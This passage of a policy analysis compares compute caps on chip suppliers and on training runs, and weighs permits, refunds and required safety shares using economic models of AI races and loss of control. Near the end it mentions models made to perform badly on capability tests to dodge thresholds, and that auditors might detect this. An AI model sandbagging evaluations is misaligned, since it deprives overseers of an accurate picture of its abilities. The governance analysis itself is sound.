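This suits their aims because inference accounts for a large share of AI's emissions and brings in most of the revenue. They estimate that OpenAI uses roughly 10^27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, about as much compute as training one leading model.

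Under their plan, the government would give permits away, so that companies would have less reason to move abroad. Each company's allocation would be

recent FLOP used for inference × benchmark energy per FLOP × an adjustment factor.

Companies could trade permits or save them for later years. An efficient company would have permits left over to sell.

By the definition used here, this permit scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than a cap. A company that exactly meets the benchmark and has an adjustment factor of 1 gets enough permits to keep running the same number of operations. If it runs more operations next year, its later allocation grows too. A stricter benchmark would reduce the energy used per operation, but the number of operations could still increase.

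Bornstein and Bedi do prove that a company uses less compute when permits have a price. In their model, a company that uses *x* FLOP loses performance worth 1/*x*^*k* and pays *a* for each FLOP. Without permits it chooses

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)),

and with a permit price of *b* it chooses

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

If *k* is 1 and a permit doubles the cost of a FLOP, the company uses about 29 per cent less compute. But the proof takes the permit price as given. If the government issued nearly as many permits as companies wanted, the price would be close to zero and so would the reduction.

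A strict limit on inference could increase risk if capability research is the main danger. In the earlier example, suppose the government cut customers' compute from 45 units to 36. If the risk came from running models for customers, it would fall from 10 to 8. But if the risk came from capability research and the developer moved the 9 spare units there, it would rise from 10 to 11.8. The developer might eventually have fewer chips because of the lost revenue, though Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer with willing investors can fund research well beyond what its customers pay for.

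### Better algorithms under either cap

Williams points out that a limit on one polluting input can lead firms to switch to another that is equally polluting but unregulated. For AI, the obvious substitute is better algorithms. A developer that can't get more chips or do a larger training run can try to get more from the compute it has.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Part of this drop came from cheaper hardware, but the compute needed for that accuracy also halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

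For today's language models, the estimates quoted earlier of yearly improvement in training methods range from threefold to sixtyfold. Epoch AI's figure for falling costs implies about a ninefold improvement after excluding the effect of cheaper chips, although it measures cost rather than training compute.

A cap's effect depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that, without a cap, developers' compute would grow fourfold a year, the fast rate Gan assumes, and better algorithms would make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. Together these amount to a twelvefold gain in a year. If a cap froze compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, that gain would take about 27 months. If algorithms instead improved ninefold a year, one uncapped year's progress would take about 20 months under the cap, and if they improved sixtyfold, it would take about 16.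 A freeze would therefore add about 4 to 15 months to each year of progress.

This calculation treats the two caps alike, but a supplier cap should do better, because developers need chips to test new algorithms. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a developer that lost a fifth of its research compute would do research about 11 per cent more slowly. Under a run cap, however, a developer could move compute from its largest run into experiments and would then probably discover better methods sooner, unless the law also restricted that research, as the draft treaty would.

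A cap might also encourage developers to look harder for efficient methods. Bornstein and Bedi think American export controls had this effect on DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of the cost after the controls restricted its access to the best chips. This is plausible, but developers with plenty of chips have also become more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi themselves note that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Most of DeepSeek's improvements might have happened anyway, and nobody has separated the effect of scarcity from the general trend.

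Better algorithms also change who can build a dangerous model. According to Pilz and colleagues, each year more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, which gives them and governments some time to prepare defences before others reach the same abilities.

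A run cap would shrink the richest developer's lead over its rivals. It could no longer do a larger run than they could, so its lead would depend on better methods, better data and whatever it could do with more chips after training. As algorithms improved, every developer that could afford a run at the limit might reach the same dangerous ability at about the same time. At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, or about $210 million a run, dozens of companies could already afford one. A supplier cap would let the largest developers concentrate their chips on one run, so they would probably keep their lead. That is bad for competition, but it would give a government fewer places to look for the first dangerous model.

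## Whether a cap gives developers a reason to invest in safety

A developer can make AI less dangerous by developing less of it or by developing it more carefully. Both caps make developers do less, but the most direct argument is that neither makes them more careful.

### Activity and care

The argument comes from the economics of accidents. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do a risky thing from how much of it they do. A driver can cause fewer accidents by driving more slowly or by driving fewer miles. If drivers pay only for accidents that result from carelessness, they will drive carefully but too much, because a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If they pay for every accident, they have a reason to drive carefully and to drive less.

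A supplier cap makes each unit of compute more expensive, but a developer that tests its models for months pays the same extra amount per unit as one that skips the tests. Similarly, a tax on each mile driven would make people drive less, but it would charge careful and reckless drivers the same rate.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, and each unit causes other people an expected harm of 2 (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). Spending 60 on safety would lower this to 1 per unit, which would be worth doing because it would prevent 100 of expected harm. The table shows what the developer would pay in total under two charges.

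| | No safety spending | Spends 60 on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge of 2 per unit of compute | 200 | 200 + 60 = 260 |
| Charge equal to expected harm | 200 | 100 + 60 = 160 |

The developer saves 60 by ignoring safety under the surcharge, but saves 40 by paying for safety under the charge on harm. A supplier cap with a permit price of 2 has the same effect as the surcharge.

Under a cap, developers still have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits, lost customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to them. In the example, a developer that expected to bear more than 60 per cent of any harm would spend the 60 with or without the surcharge.

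A tight cap could weaken even these existing reasons. Much safety work is a fixed cost, because researchers can work out how to test or control a model once and then use the method on every copy. Suppose safety work costs 60 and reduces the harm from each unit of compute from 2 to 1. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused would do the work if it used 100 units, because that would prevent 100 of harm. If a cap cut its compute to 50 units, the work would prevent only 50 of harm, so the developer would skip it. Total harm would be 100 in both cases, because the cap would have replaced the safety spending instead of adding to it.

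### Counting fuel and counting smoke

A carbon cap on fuel suppliers likewise gives a factory no reason to capture its carbon unless the government grants credit for doing so.

The American sulphur dioxide programme avoided this problem by requiring a permit for each tonne emitted. Suppose a power station would emit 10,000 tonnes a year without a scrubber, and a scrubber would remove 90 per cent of that. With the scrubber, the station needs only 1,000 permits. If permits cost $150 each, it saves $1.35 million a year, which it can set against the cost of the scrubber. If the government had instead required permits for the sulphur in the coal, the station would have needed 10,000 with or without the scrubber.

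Failing to reward carbon capture does little damage, at least if Williams is right that capture is not economically viable, because few factories would capture their carbon even with a reward. A similar gap in the rules would matter more for AI if safety work could greatly reduce the danger from a given amount of compute. But nobody can measure the danger of an AI model the way a power station can measure sulphur with a meter in its chimney.

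### A run cap with one limit for everyone

Unlike a supplier cap, a run cap applies to the developer, which makes the decisions about safety. But if the limit is the same for everyone, it doesn't reward developers for being safer. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, for example, a careless developer is allowed to train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and faces no added penalty for its carelessness, while a developer with excellent safeguards is not allowed to train one with 2 × 10^26.

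To give developers a reason to invest in safety, a duty therefore has to fall on them and also become lighter when they are safer or heavier when they are more dangerous. A flat cap on training runs falls on developers, but it stays the same however safe they are.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty comes closer to giving developers a reason to invest in safety, because they would want to satisfy the inspectors who approve those runs. However, the inspectors would mainly check how capable the model was becoming. Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would prohibit runs outside the exempted fields, however careful the developer was.

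If a run cap kept a developer from doing a larger training run, the developer would have chips and money left over. It might spend them on safety, but it could just as well run more experiments, buy better data or serve more customers. The cap wouldn't make safety more attractive than these other uses.

### When more expensive compute makes AI safer

A supplier cap might still affect safety indirectly, because developers use compute for both safety and performance and could divide it differently when its price rises. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

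Each developer buys compute at the same price. It uses an amount *X*ₚ to improve performance, *p*, and an amount *X*ₛ to improve safety, *s*:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, and *α* and *β* measure how strongly each responds to more compute. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one.

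The most important number, *θ*, is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer puts more compute into safety. If *θ* is negative, better performance makes safety easier. That might be true of self-driving cars, since people are unlikely to buy a fast one that crashes.

The developers then compete for a prize. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's total, so a developer that performs three times as well as its only rival wins 75 per cent of the time. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer is harmed. Each developer therefore wants the industry to be safe, but would also like to use its own compute to win.

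Claim 1 of the paper says that when the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*.

The reason is that a higher price makes developers buy less compute for both purposes. Less performance compute makes their systems easier to keep safe, but less safety compute makes them more dangerous. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that *s* is proportional to

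*X*ₛ^*α* × *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*).

If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by *c*, its odds of safety change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). (The paper's introduction words the condition differently, but this formula supports Claim 1.)

Jensen and colleagues illustrate the claim with *α* and *β* both equal to 0.5, which puts the dividing line at *θ* = 1. The table shows the effect of halving both kinds of compute for two such developers, each starting from odds of 4.

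| *θ* | Odds of safety multiply by | Chance that one developer avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 85% | 72% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 77% | 59% |

A supplier cap could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous through this route, and nobody has measured *θ*. Jensen and colleagues suggest that cheaper compute might sometimes improve safety, citing a finding by Bai and colleagues that language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless scale similarly with size. But harmlessness in a chatbot is very different from avoiding a catastrophe, and the finding is from 2022.

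The same formula gives a more favourable result for a run cap, which Jensen and colleagues do not model. If a cap halved the compute for performance and left the compute for safety unchanged, the odds of safety would rise for any *θ* above zero. They would double with a *θ* of 2 and rise by 19 per cent with a *θ* of 0.5. A supplier cap lacks this advantage because it raises the price of chips for safety researchers too.

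A real run cap would not work so neatly, because developers could move compute from their largest run into experiments.

### Favouring one developer

Governments might favor some developers over others. A country could exempt its leading company from a supplier cap, or reserve cheap chips for a company it considered careful. Jensen and colleagues test this idea by letting one developer pay less for compute than the others.

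A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can put its subsidised compute into safety instead of performance. A small subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, because the developer uses it to race harder while its rivals are still close enough to respond.

The result for large subsidies depends on the size of the prize being fixed. If a more capable system earned a larger prize, a developer with no serious rivals would still want better performance, and the chance of disaster might not fall as much.

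The effect on safety also depends on which developer the government helps. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and halve the price of compute for one or both. When *θ* is moderately high, helping only the more productive developer is safest. Its lead grows, which lets it be more careful, whereas helping its rival would narrow the gap and encourage both to neglect safety. When *θ* is very high, helping neither is safest.

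The comparison is less clear when *θ* is low, meaning that safety and performance conflict little. In that case, if each developer could cause a disaster, it is better to help the less productive one than the more productive one, because a close race does less harm and a developer that has fallen far behind is the one likely to neglect safety.

Favouring the more careful developer doesn't reliably reduce the risk of disaster in the model either. Suppose one developer thinks safety is expensive and the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner could cause a disaster, helping the first is safer, provided their beliefs differ enough. If any developer could cause one, helping the developer that fears a disaster less is sometimes safer. The advantage relieves some of the pressure on that developer, and its more cautious rival won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

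Free permits would not necessarily subsidize a developer in this way. If the developer could sell a permit, using it would mean giving up the permit's market price, so each additional unit of compute would cost the developer as much as it costs everyone else. An exemption, or a free permit that the developer could not sell, would give it cheaper compute than its rivals.

These results are tentative. Jensen and colleagues found them by solving the model by computer for many chosen values, so they are patterns rather than proofs, except for the scaling formula behind Claim 1. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, although a high permit price might well drive out the smaller ones. The model also has a price for compute but no fixed supply. Under a real cap, a permit that one developer buys is unavailable to its rivals, so a rich developer might buy permits partly to hold others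 back. The model doesn't show whether that would make the race worse or end it sooner.

### More time for safety research

A cap might also make AI safer without changing anyone's incentives. If capabilities advance more slowly, researchers have more time to learn how to make each new model safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument for slowing AI development in September 2026.

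*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out when extra time helps. Its model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, which takes 18 months at full speed. Catastrophe means permanently losing control of AI. The *hazard* at any moment is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't occurred already. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

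A pause gives researchers time to learn, but it also leaves the current model in use for longer. The net saving from one more month is approximately

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start, the numbers are 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, so a month of delay removes about 0.117 of hazard. Later the current model is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. By month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good.

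Gan's figures come mostly from judgments by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent at full speed and 40 per cent under strict safety rules. Gan chose *m* so that a 12-month pause at the start would reproduce the 40 per cent, so the model is not evidence of how productive safety research is. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would only add danger.

A cap on compute also differs from a pause. Gan does not run the case in which a supplier cap freezes compute at its starting level and developers divide it as before. The equations imply that such a freeze would lengthen the 18 months to about 32 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 63 per cent. The freeze would cause a slightly longer delay than the 12-month pause but remove much less risk. Much of the delay would come late, when the models are already dangerous. The second half of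 the rise in capability would take nearly eight months instead of three.

Even this figure may be too favourable to a supplier cap. In the model, the speed of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount, so a freeze does not slow it. In practice, safety researchers also need chips for their experiments. But a government could impose the cap years before the period Gan models, and the extra time would then come while AI was weaker and less dangerous to leave running.

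A run cap could act more like a pause if it stopped models from becoming more capable. Developers would keep their chips, and the effect would depend heavily on how they used them. In Gan's model, researchers learn about twice as fast as usual during a pause if the chips from capability research go to safety, and half as fast if every chip goes to customers. In the second case, the pause also stops being worthwhile about two months sooner.

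But a run cap doesn't require a developer to use the chips for safety. Gan also assumes that extra safety compute brings diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of all compute from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. On that assumption, a developer that wanted much more safety knowledge would need both more compute and more time.

### Does scarcity calm a race?

A developer that wants to slow down may fear that a rival will not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much this fear matters. In its model, three developers each choose how much of their compute to put into capability research. Arriving first improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

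A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough hazard. Gan calculates the required amount as

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is how much they discount the future each month, *κ* is how much arriving earlier helps a developer win the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, this comes to 8.3 percentage points of hazard. The prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, impatience accounts for 0.25, and the other 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates.

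If the developers all agreed to put the same share of their compute into research, nobody could gain on the others, and a month of delay would need to remove only 0.25 points of hazard to be worthwhile. They would take 69 months instead of 18, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their compute into research, so the fast race is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

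No term in the formula depends on how much compute there is. A supplier cap would slow developers down, but each would still require the same reduction in hazard before accepting another month of delay.

The cap could also make each further month of delay less useful. If compute were frozen at the start, Gan's equations imply that another month would reduce the hazard by about 4.5 points instead of 8.3. Developers content with a research share of 50 per cent would then want a higher one. If all three raised it to 95 per cent, the highest the model allows, they would finish in about 23 months with a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the freeze would have had no benefit.

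That is an extreme case, because Gan's developers lose nothing when they stop serving customers, while real developers need the revenue. Anthropic also has less compute to shift away from customers than the developers in the model, which start with 45 per cent of their compute serving customers. As Gan notes, at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending already goes to something other than paying customers. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it fits the earlier evidence that developers short of chips would probably cut customers' compute before their own research.

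*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives more reason for hope. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety improves at its own constant speed, *g*. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. The firms can *race*, going as fast as they can whatever happens, or *pace*, which in the simplest case means advancing together no faster than safety allows.

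Suppose the risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. Let *α* be how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* how fast it shrinks with its rival's. (This *α* and *β* have nothing to do with those in the model by Jensen and colleagues.) Pacing can last only if the risk is at least

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*),

and racing stops being stable if the risk is above

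(1 − *g*) × *α*.

Between these two levels of risk, the firms might race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Frightened firms are therefore more likely to hold back, and so are firms that expect safety to keep up. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1, so the firms could do either at a risk of 0.9.

Fudenberg and Koh do not model a compute cap, but one would presumably lower the top speed. If that speed fell from 1 to 0.75, then by the same reasoning 0.75 − *g* would replace 1 − *g*, and the two values would halve to 0.25 and 0.5. At a risk of 0.9, racing would no longer be stable, because a firm has less to gain by breaking away when it can't go much faster than safety progresses. This would still hold if the cap also slowed safety progress by a quarter, although the values would then fall only to 0.375 and 0.75.

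The two models' results differ mainly because developers have different options in each. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot get around a lower speed limit, while developers in Gan's can partly make up for scarce compute by taking it from customers. A supplier cap looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model if developers have already moved most of their compute into research, and more like Gan's if they still have many customers to drop. Developers don't decide how much to invest in safety in either model. Safety improves by itself in Fudenberg and Koh's model and gets a fixed share of compute in Gan's.

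The two caps would probably also change who is in the race. A run cap tends to shrink the leader's advantage, which would leave more developers close to the frontier. In Gan's model, having more developers raises the risk of catastrophe. With two developers, each puts 11 per cent of its compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, those figures are 50 and 75 per cent, and with four they are 95 and 81 per cent. This assumes that adding a developer does not by itself make the industry more dangerous. If it does, each developer may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

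A close race may, however, encourage safer development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. If companies behave similarly, a supplier cap that let the richest developers buy most of the chips could make the others more reckless. A run cap would leave fewer developers far behind. But the experiment is only weak evidence, because people playing a game have much less to lose than a company with investors, staff and a reputation.

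More care can also lead to more activity. In Gan's model, when each developer must put 25 per cent of its compute into safety instead of 5, developers raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common limit on research to the same safety requirement lowers it to 4 per cent. That limit applies to the share of compute each developer spends on research, so neither a supplier cap nor a run cap quite matches it. But the result is a reason to consider limiting activity even if the limit doesn't reward care.

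## Ways to make either cap reward safety

A government could add a second rule to either cap so that careful developers do better than careless ones. It could refund part of the price of compute, restrict suppliers to approved buyers, require fewer permits from safer developers, or set the share of compute that goes to safety research. Each of these rules requires someone to judge what a developer has done about safety, which a supplier cap alone does not.

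### Refunds for safe handling

Many shops charge a deposit on drinks bottles and refund it when the customer brings the bottle back. A tax on litter would be hard to collect, because people who drop bottles don't report themselves. A deposit has the same effect as the tax, since only people who don't return their bottles end up paying.

Two economists, Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, show that the idea works for pollution in general. A tax on a product, combined with a subsidy for making or disposing of it cleanly, can have exactly the same effect as a tax on the pollution. If a buyer pays a deposit of *t* on each of *x* units and gets *t* back on each of the *y* units handled cleanly, the total is

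*t* × *x* − *t* × *y* = *t* × (*x* − *y*),

which is a charge of *t* on the units handled badly.

Safety in AI is a matter of degree, so the refund would have to be too. Suppose the surcharge is *s* per unit of compute and a developer's safety work brings the expected harm down to *h* per unit. If the refund is *s* − *h*, a developer that uses *X* units pays

*s* × *X* − (*s* − *h*) × *X* = *h* × *X*,

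which is the harm it is expected to cause.

In the previous section's example, a developer with 100 units of compute could spend 60 on safety to lower the expected harm from 2 to 1 per unit, but it had no reason to, because the surcharge was 2 per unit either way. If that reduction earns a refund of 1 per unit, the developer pays 200, gets 100 back and spends 60 on the safety work. The total of 160 is less than the 200 it would pay without the work, so it does the work. Lowering the harm further, from 1 to 0.9, would earn it another 10.

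Chip suppliers would pay the surcharge and pass it on in their prices, and the developer would claim the refund. The government wouldn't have to catch careless companies, as it would if it taxed harm, because careful companies would bring their evidence to claim refunds. *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2003) describes how some governments treat mines this way. The mining company pays a deposit based on the amount of hazardous waste it is expected to leave, and gets money back according to how much it cleans up.

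A subsidy for safety without the surcharge would be riskier because it would make AI development cheaper, which would lead to more of it. Jensen and colleagues found that even a small subsidy to one developer can make a race more dangerous.

Under a supplier cap, the permit price serves as the surcharge. Suppose permits cost 2 per unit and every developer starts to earn a refund of 1 for safety. Developers bid for more compute because it now costs them less, but the government issues no more permits, so total compute stays the same and the price rises to about 3. Careful developers still pay 2 after the refund, while a careless one would pay 3, so safety still earns a reward. The government would have to pay refunds in money, because refunds in extra permits would loosen the cap.

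Under a cap on individual training runs, developers don't pay for compute allowances, so there is no payment to refund. A government could require a deposit before each large run, as it might before a mine opens, but it would be hard to know when to return it. Inspectors can measure the waste at a closed mine, whereas a model might seem harmless for a year and then turn out to be dangerous, perhaps after someone has copied it.

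Fullerton and Wolverton list several problems with refunds, most of which would also arise with AI. The government has to identify and subsidise every clean activity. If it paid for testing but not security, developers would test too much and neglect security. The right refund for the same measure can also differ between companies. And a generous subsidy for waste disposal can tempt people to steal waste or "create waste" to collect the money. A developer might similarly run thousands of pointless safety tests.

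The larger difficulty is that a completed safety test doesn't prove a model is safe the way a returned bottle proves nobody littered it.

### Serving only approved buyers

Under conditional access, suppliers may serve only buyers that meet set standards. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule included a version of this that let approved data centre companies exceed the ordinary quotas. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies based in close allies could likely have placed hundreds of thousands of chips around the world this way.

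BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required applicants to have a good record, or at least a credible plan, on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. They also had to comply with American export law, respect human rights and avoid ties to certain foreign military bodies. An earlier version of BIS's programme required applicants to let American officials inspect their sites.

These conditions mainly protect chips and models from theft and keep them away from rival governments. Preventing theft is part of safety, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But a company could meet every condition and still train a dangerous model carelessly, so a government that wanted safer models would have to add conditions on how developers test and control them.

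A pass mark gives a developer a strong reason to reach it but no reason to go further. Suppose access to 100 units of compute is worth 300 to the developer in the earlier example, and the standard requires the safety work that costs 60. The developer will do that work. Suppose it could then spend another 20 to lower the expected harm from 1 to 0.5 per unit, which would spare other people 50. Under the refund, it would receive that 50 and gain 30 overall, but under conditional access it would receive nothing. A developer that needed to spend 400 to reach the standard would give up, and would have no reason to make smaller improvements either.

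More levels of approval would help. If meeting a basic safety standard allowed a developer 1,000 chips, a higher one 10,000 and a very high one 100,000, more developers would have a level within reach. With enough levels, the system would start to resemble a refund given as access to chips instead of money.

The supplier has to turn away buyers without approval, but it is in a poor position to judge them, so the government or an outside auditor has to decide who qualifies. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubts that BIS could have enforced the American rule. For small orders, BIS would have relied heavily on what buyers said about their own purchases, and exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes its chips on to someone else. The paper also warns that, to get approval, data centres in most countries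 would have had to consider what trade secrets they were willing to show the American government and how much Chinese business they could afford to lose.

Conditional access should work better for rented compute than for chips. A chip maker has little control after delivery, but a cloud provider can suspend a customer that stops meeting the standard. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* emphasises this flexibility.

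### Fewer permits for safer developers

In February 2026, Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed a system that ties compute limits more closely to danger. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of what the model might be able to do. The regulator would then cap the total compute for all such runs in a given period and issue tradable permits. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the rating would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needed.

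In symbols,

permits needed = risk multiplier × compute used.

For example, suppose one permit covers 10^24 FLOP at a multiplier of 1 and costs $1 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP then costs $100 million in permits. If better safeguards lower the multiplier to 0.7, the developer saves $30 million, so it would spend up to that much on them. Lowering the multiplier by another 0.1 saves another $10 million.

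The reward depends on the permit price. In the early years of the European carbon market, as Christoph recounts, governments issued too many permits and the price crashed. If the same happened here and permits fell to $10,000, lowering the multiplier by 0.1 would save only $100,000, and few developers would bother. European regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47 per cent.

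This system puts the duty on developers, as a run cap does, but limits all high-stakes runs together. A rich developer could therefore buy most of the permits and do one enormous run. A government worried about the largest runs could apply the multiplier to a run cap instead. If the basic limit were 10^26 FLOP, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 might be allowed 2 × 10^26. Unlike a flat run cap, this would give developers a reason to invest in safety, but people who want a low limit because nobody knows where danger begins would probably dislike it.

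Mistakes by the evaluators would also do more damage than mistakes about a cash refund. Suppose the government issues 1,000 permits and every developer starts with a multiplier of 1, so together they can use 1,000 units of compute. If every multiplier falls to 0.5, the same permits cover 2,000 units. Total risk stays the same if each unit really has become half as dangerous. But if the true risk per unit has fallen by only a fifth, total risk rises by 60 per cent, even though the developers have followed all the rules.

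Christoph points out that banks are already subject to a similar system. Regulators require a bank to fund a larger share of its riskier assets with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. He accepts that these rules involve the same trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement, but argues that an imperfect price is better than none. Banking is a slightly worrying precedent, because before the 2008 financial crisis many banks held mortgage securities that the rules treated as fairly safe, and some of these lost most of their value.

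For enforcement, Christoph relies on random audits and penalties that increase with repeated violations. If a developer can save $30 million by lying about its safeguards, and auditors catch one lie in ten, the fine has to be more than $300 million to deter lying. Escalating penalties should deter companies that expect to do many runs, but they would do less to prevent a first violation, which might be the one that causes a catastrophe.

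Evaluators would also have to set the multiplier before the model existed, because the developer needs its permits for the training run. They could examine the developer's security, plans and earlier models, and perhaps charge it for more permits if the new model turned out worse than expected, but that wouldn't undo the run.

### Required shares of compute

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked the American government to help develop ways of "pacing" AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests several ways, including telling each leading developer how to divide its compute. For example, at least 70 per cent would have to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent would have to go to safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

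For a developer with the 50/5/45 split that Gan assumes, this would increase safety compute fivefold and cut compute for capability research by nine-tenths. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety work to make models more capable, and treats this effect as equivalent to spending another 5 per cent on capability research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the developer would do capability research a little under half as fast as before.

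Requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety work would complement a supplier cap, which limits a developer's total compute but lets it choose whether to cut compute for safety or for customers. The requirement would also limit what a developer could do with chips left idle by a run cap.

The duty would fall on the developer, and auditors with wide access inside the company would check how it used its chips. They would need to watch for outside companies acting as its research departments. For example, a "customer" could use the developer's model to produce training data and then sell the data back to the developer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

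Above the required 25 per cent, a developer gains nothing from more safety work. The rule also counts compute, not results, so a useless experiment counts as much as a brilliant one. It does make good safety research easier to justify, because the chips the developer has to set aside can't go to a new model or a paying customer anyway.

The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be better than a compute cap if someone could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below about 1 per cent a month. A safer developer could then advance faster, which would reward it for using designs that are easier to monitor or for withdrawing a model that misbehaved. A cap set at a fixed share of compute can't do this. It also provides most of its extra time while models are fairly weak, when time is less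 valuable than it will be later.

But a limit on risk depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. Required shares apply equally to everyone, and violations are easier to prove.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, prefers to wait for a warning sign. It would first have experts decide which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or building defences against misuse.

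This "if-then" approach costs much less if the danger never arrives. IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, write guidelines now, but doesn't recommend that the government or companies commit to following them. A developer would have a reason to stay below the threshold, and whether that improved safety would depend on what the threshold measured. If it measured risk, the developer could delay having to move its compute by improving its safeguards. If it measured only ability, the developer might do better by making its models perform badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to see how well it can do them.

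### How much might a safety share help?

Gan tests giving safety research a larger share of compute in the 18-month scenario from the previous section. A regulator can move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over the period. Capability research keeps half of all compute, so new models arrive on their original dates.

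This budget allows a constant safety share of about 15 per cent, up from 5, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Using more of the budget at the start works better, because early discoveries protect against all later danger and customers lose less when the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. In the best such plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent.

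Gan also tries a lower starting risk, with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The same kind of plan reduces it to 14 per cent. The plan removes just under half of the accumulated hazard in both cases, so the second result is not separate support for the policy.

Gan warns that all these results depend on the risks assumed at the start and do not estimate the real chance of catastrophe. They also depend on the previous section's assumption about how quickly safety research produces results. In the model, the danger normally ends once AI surpasses the best experts. When Gan lets the danger continue past that point, one constant plan with the same budget leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

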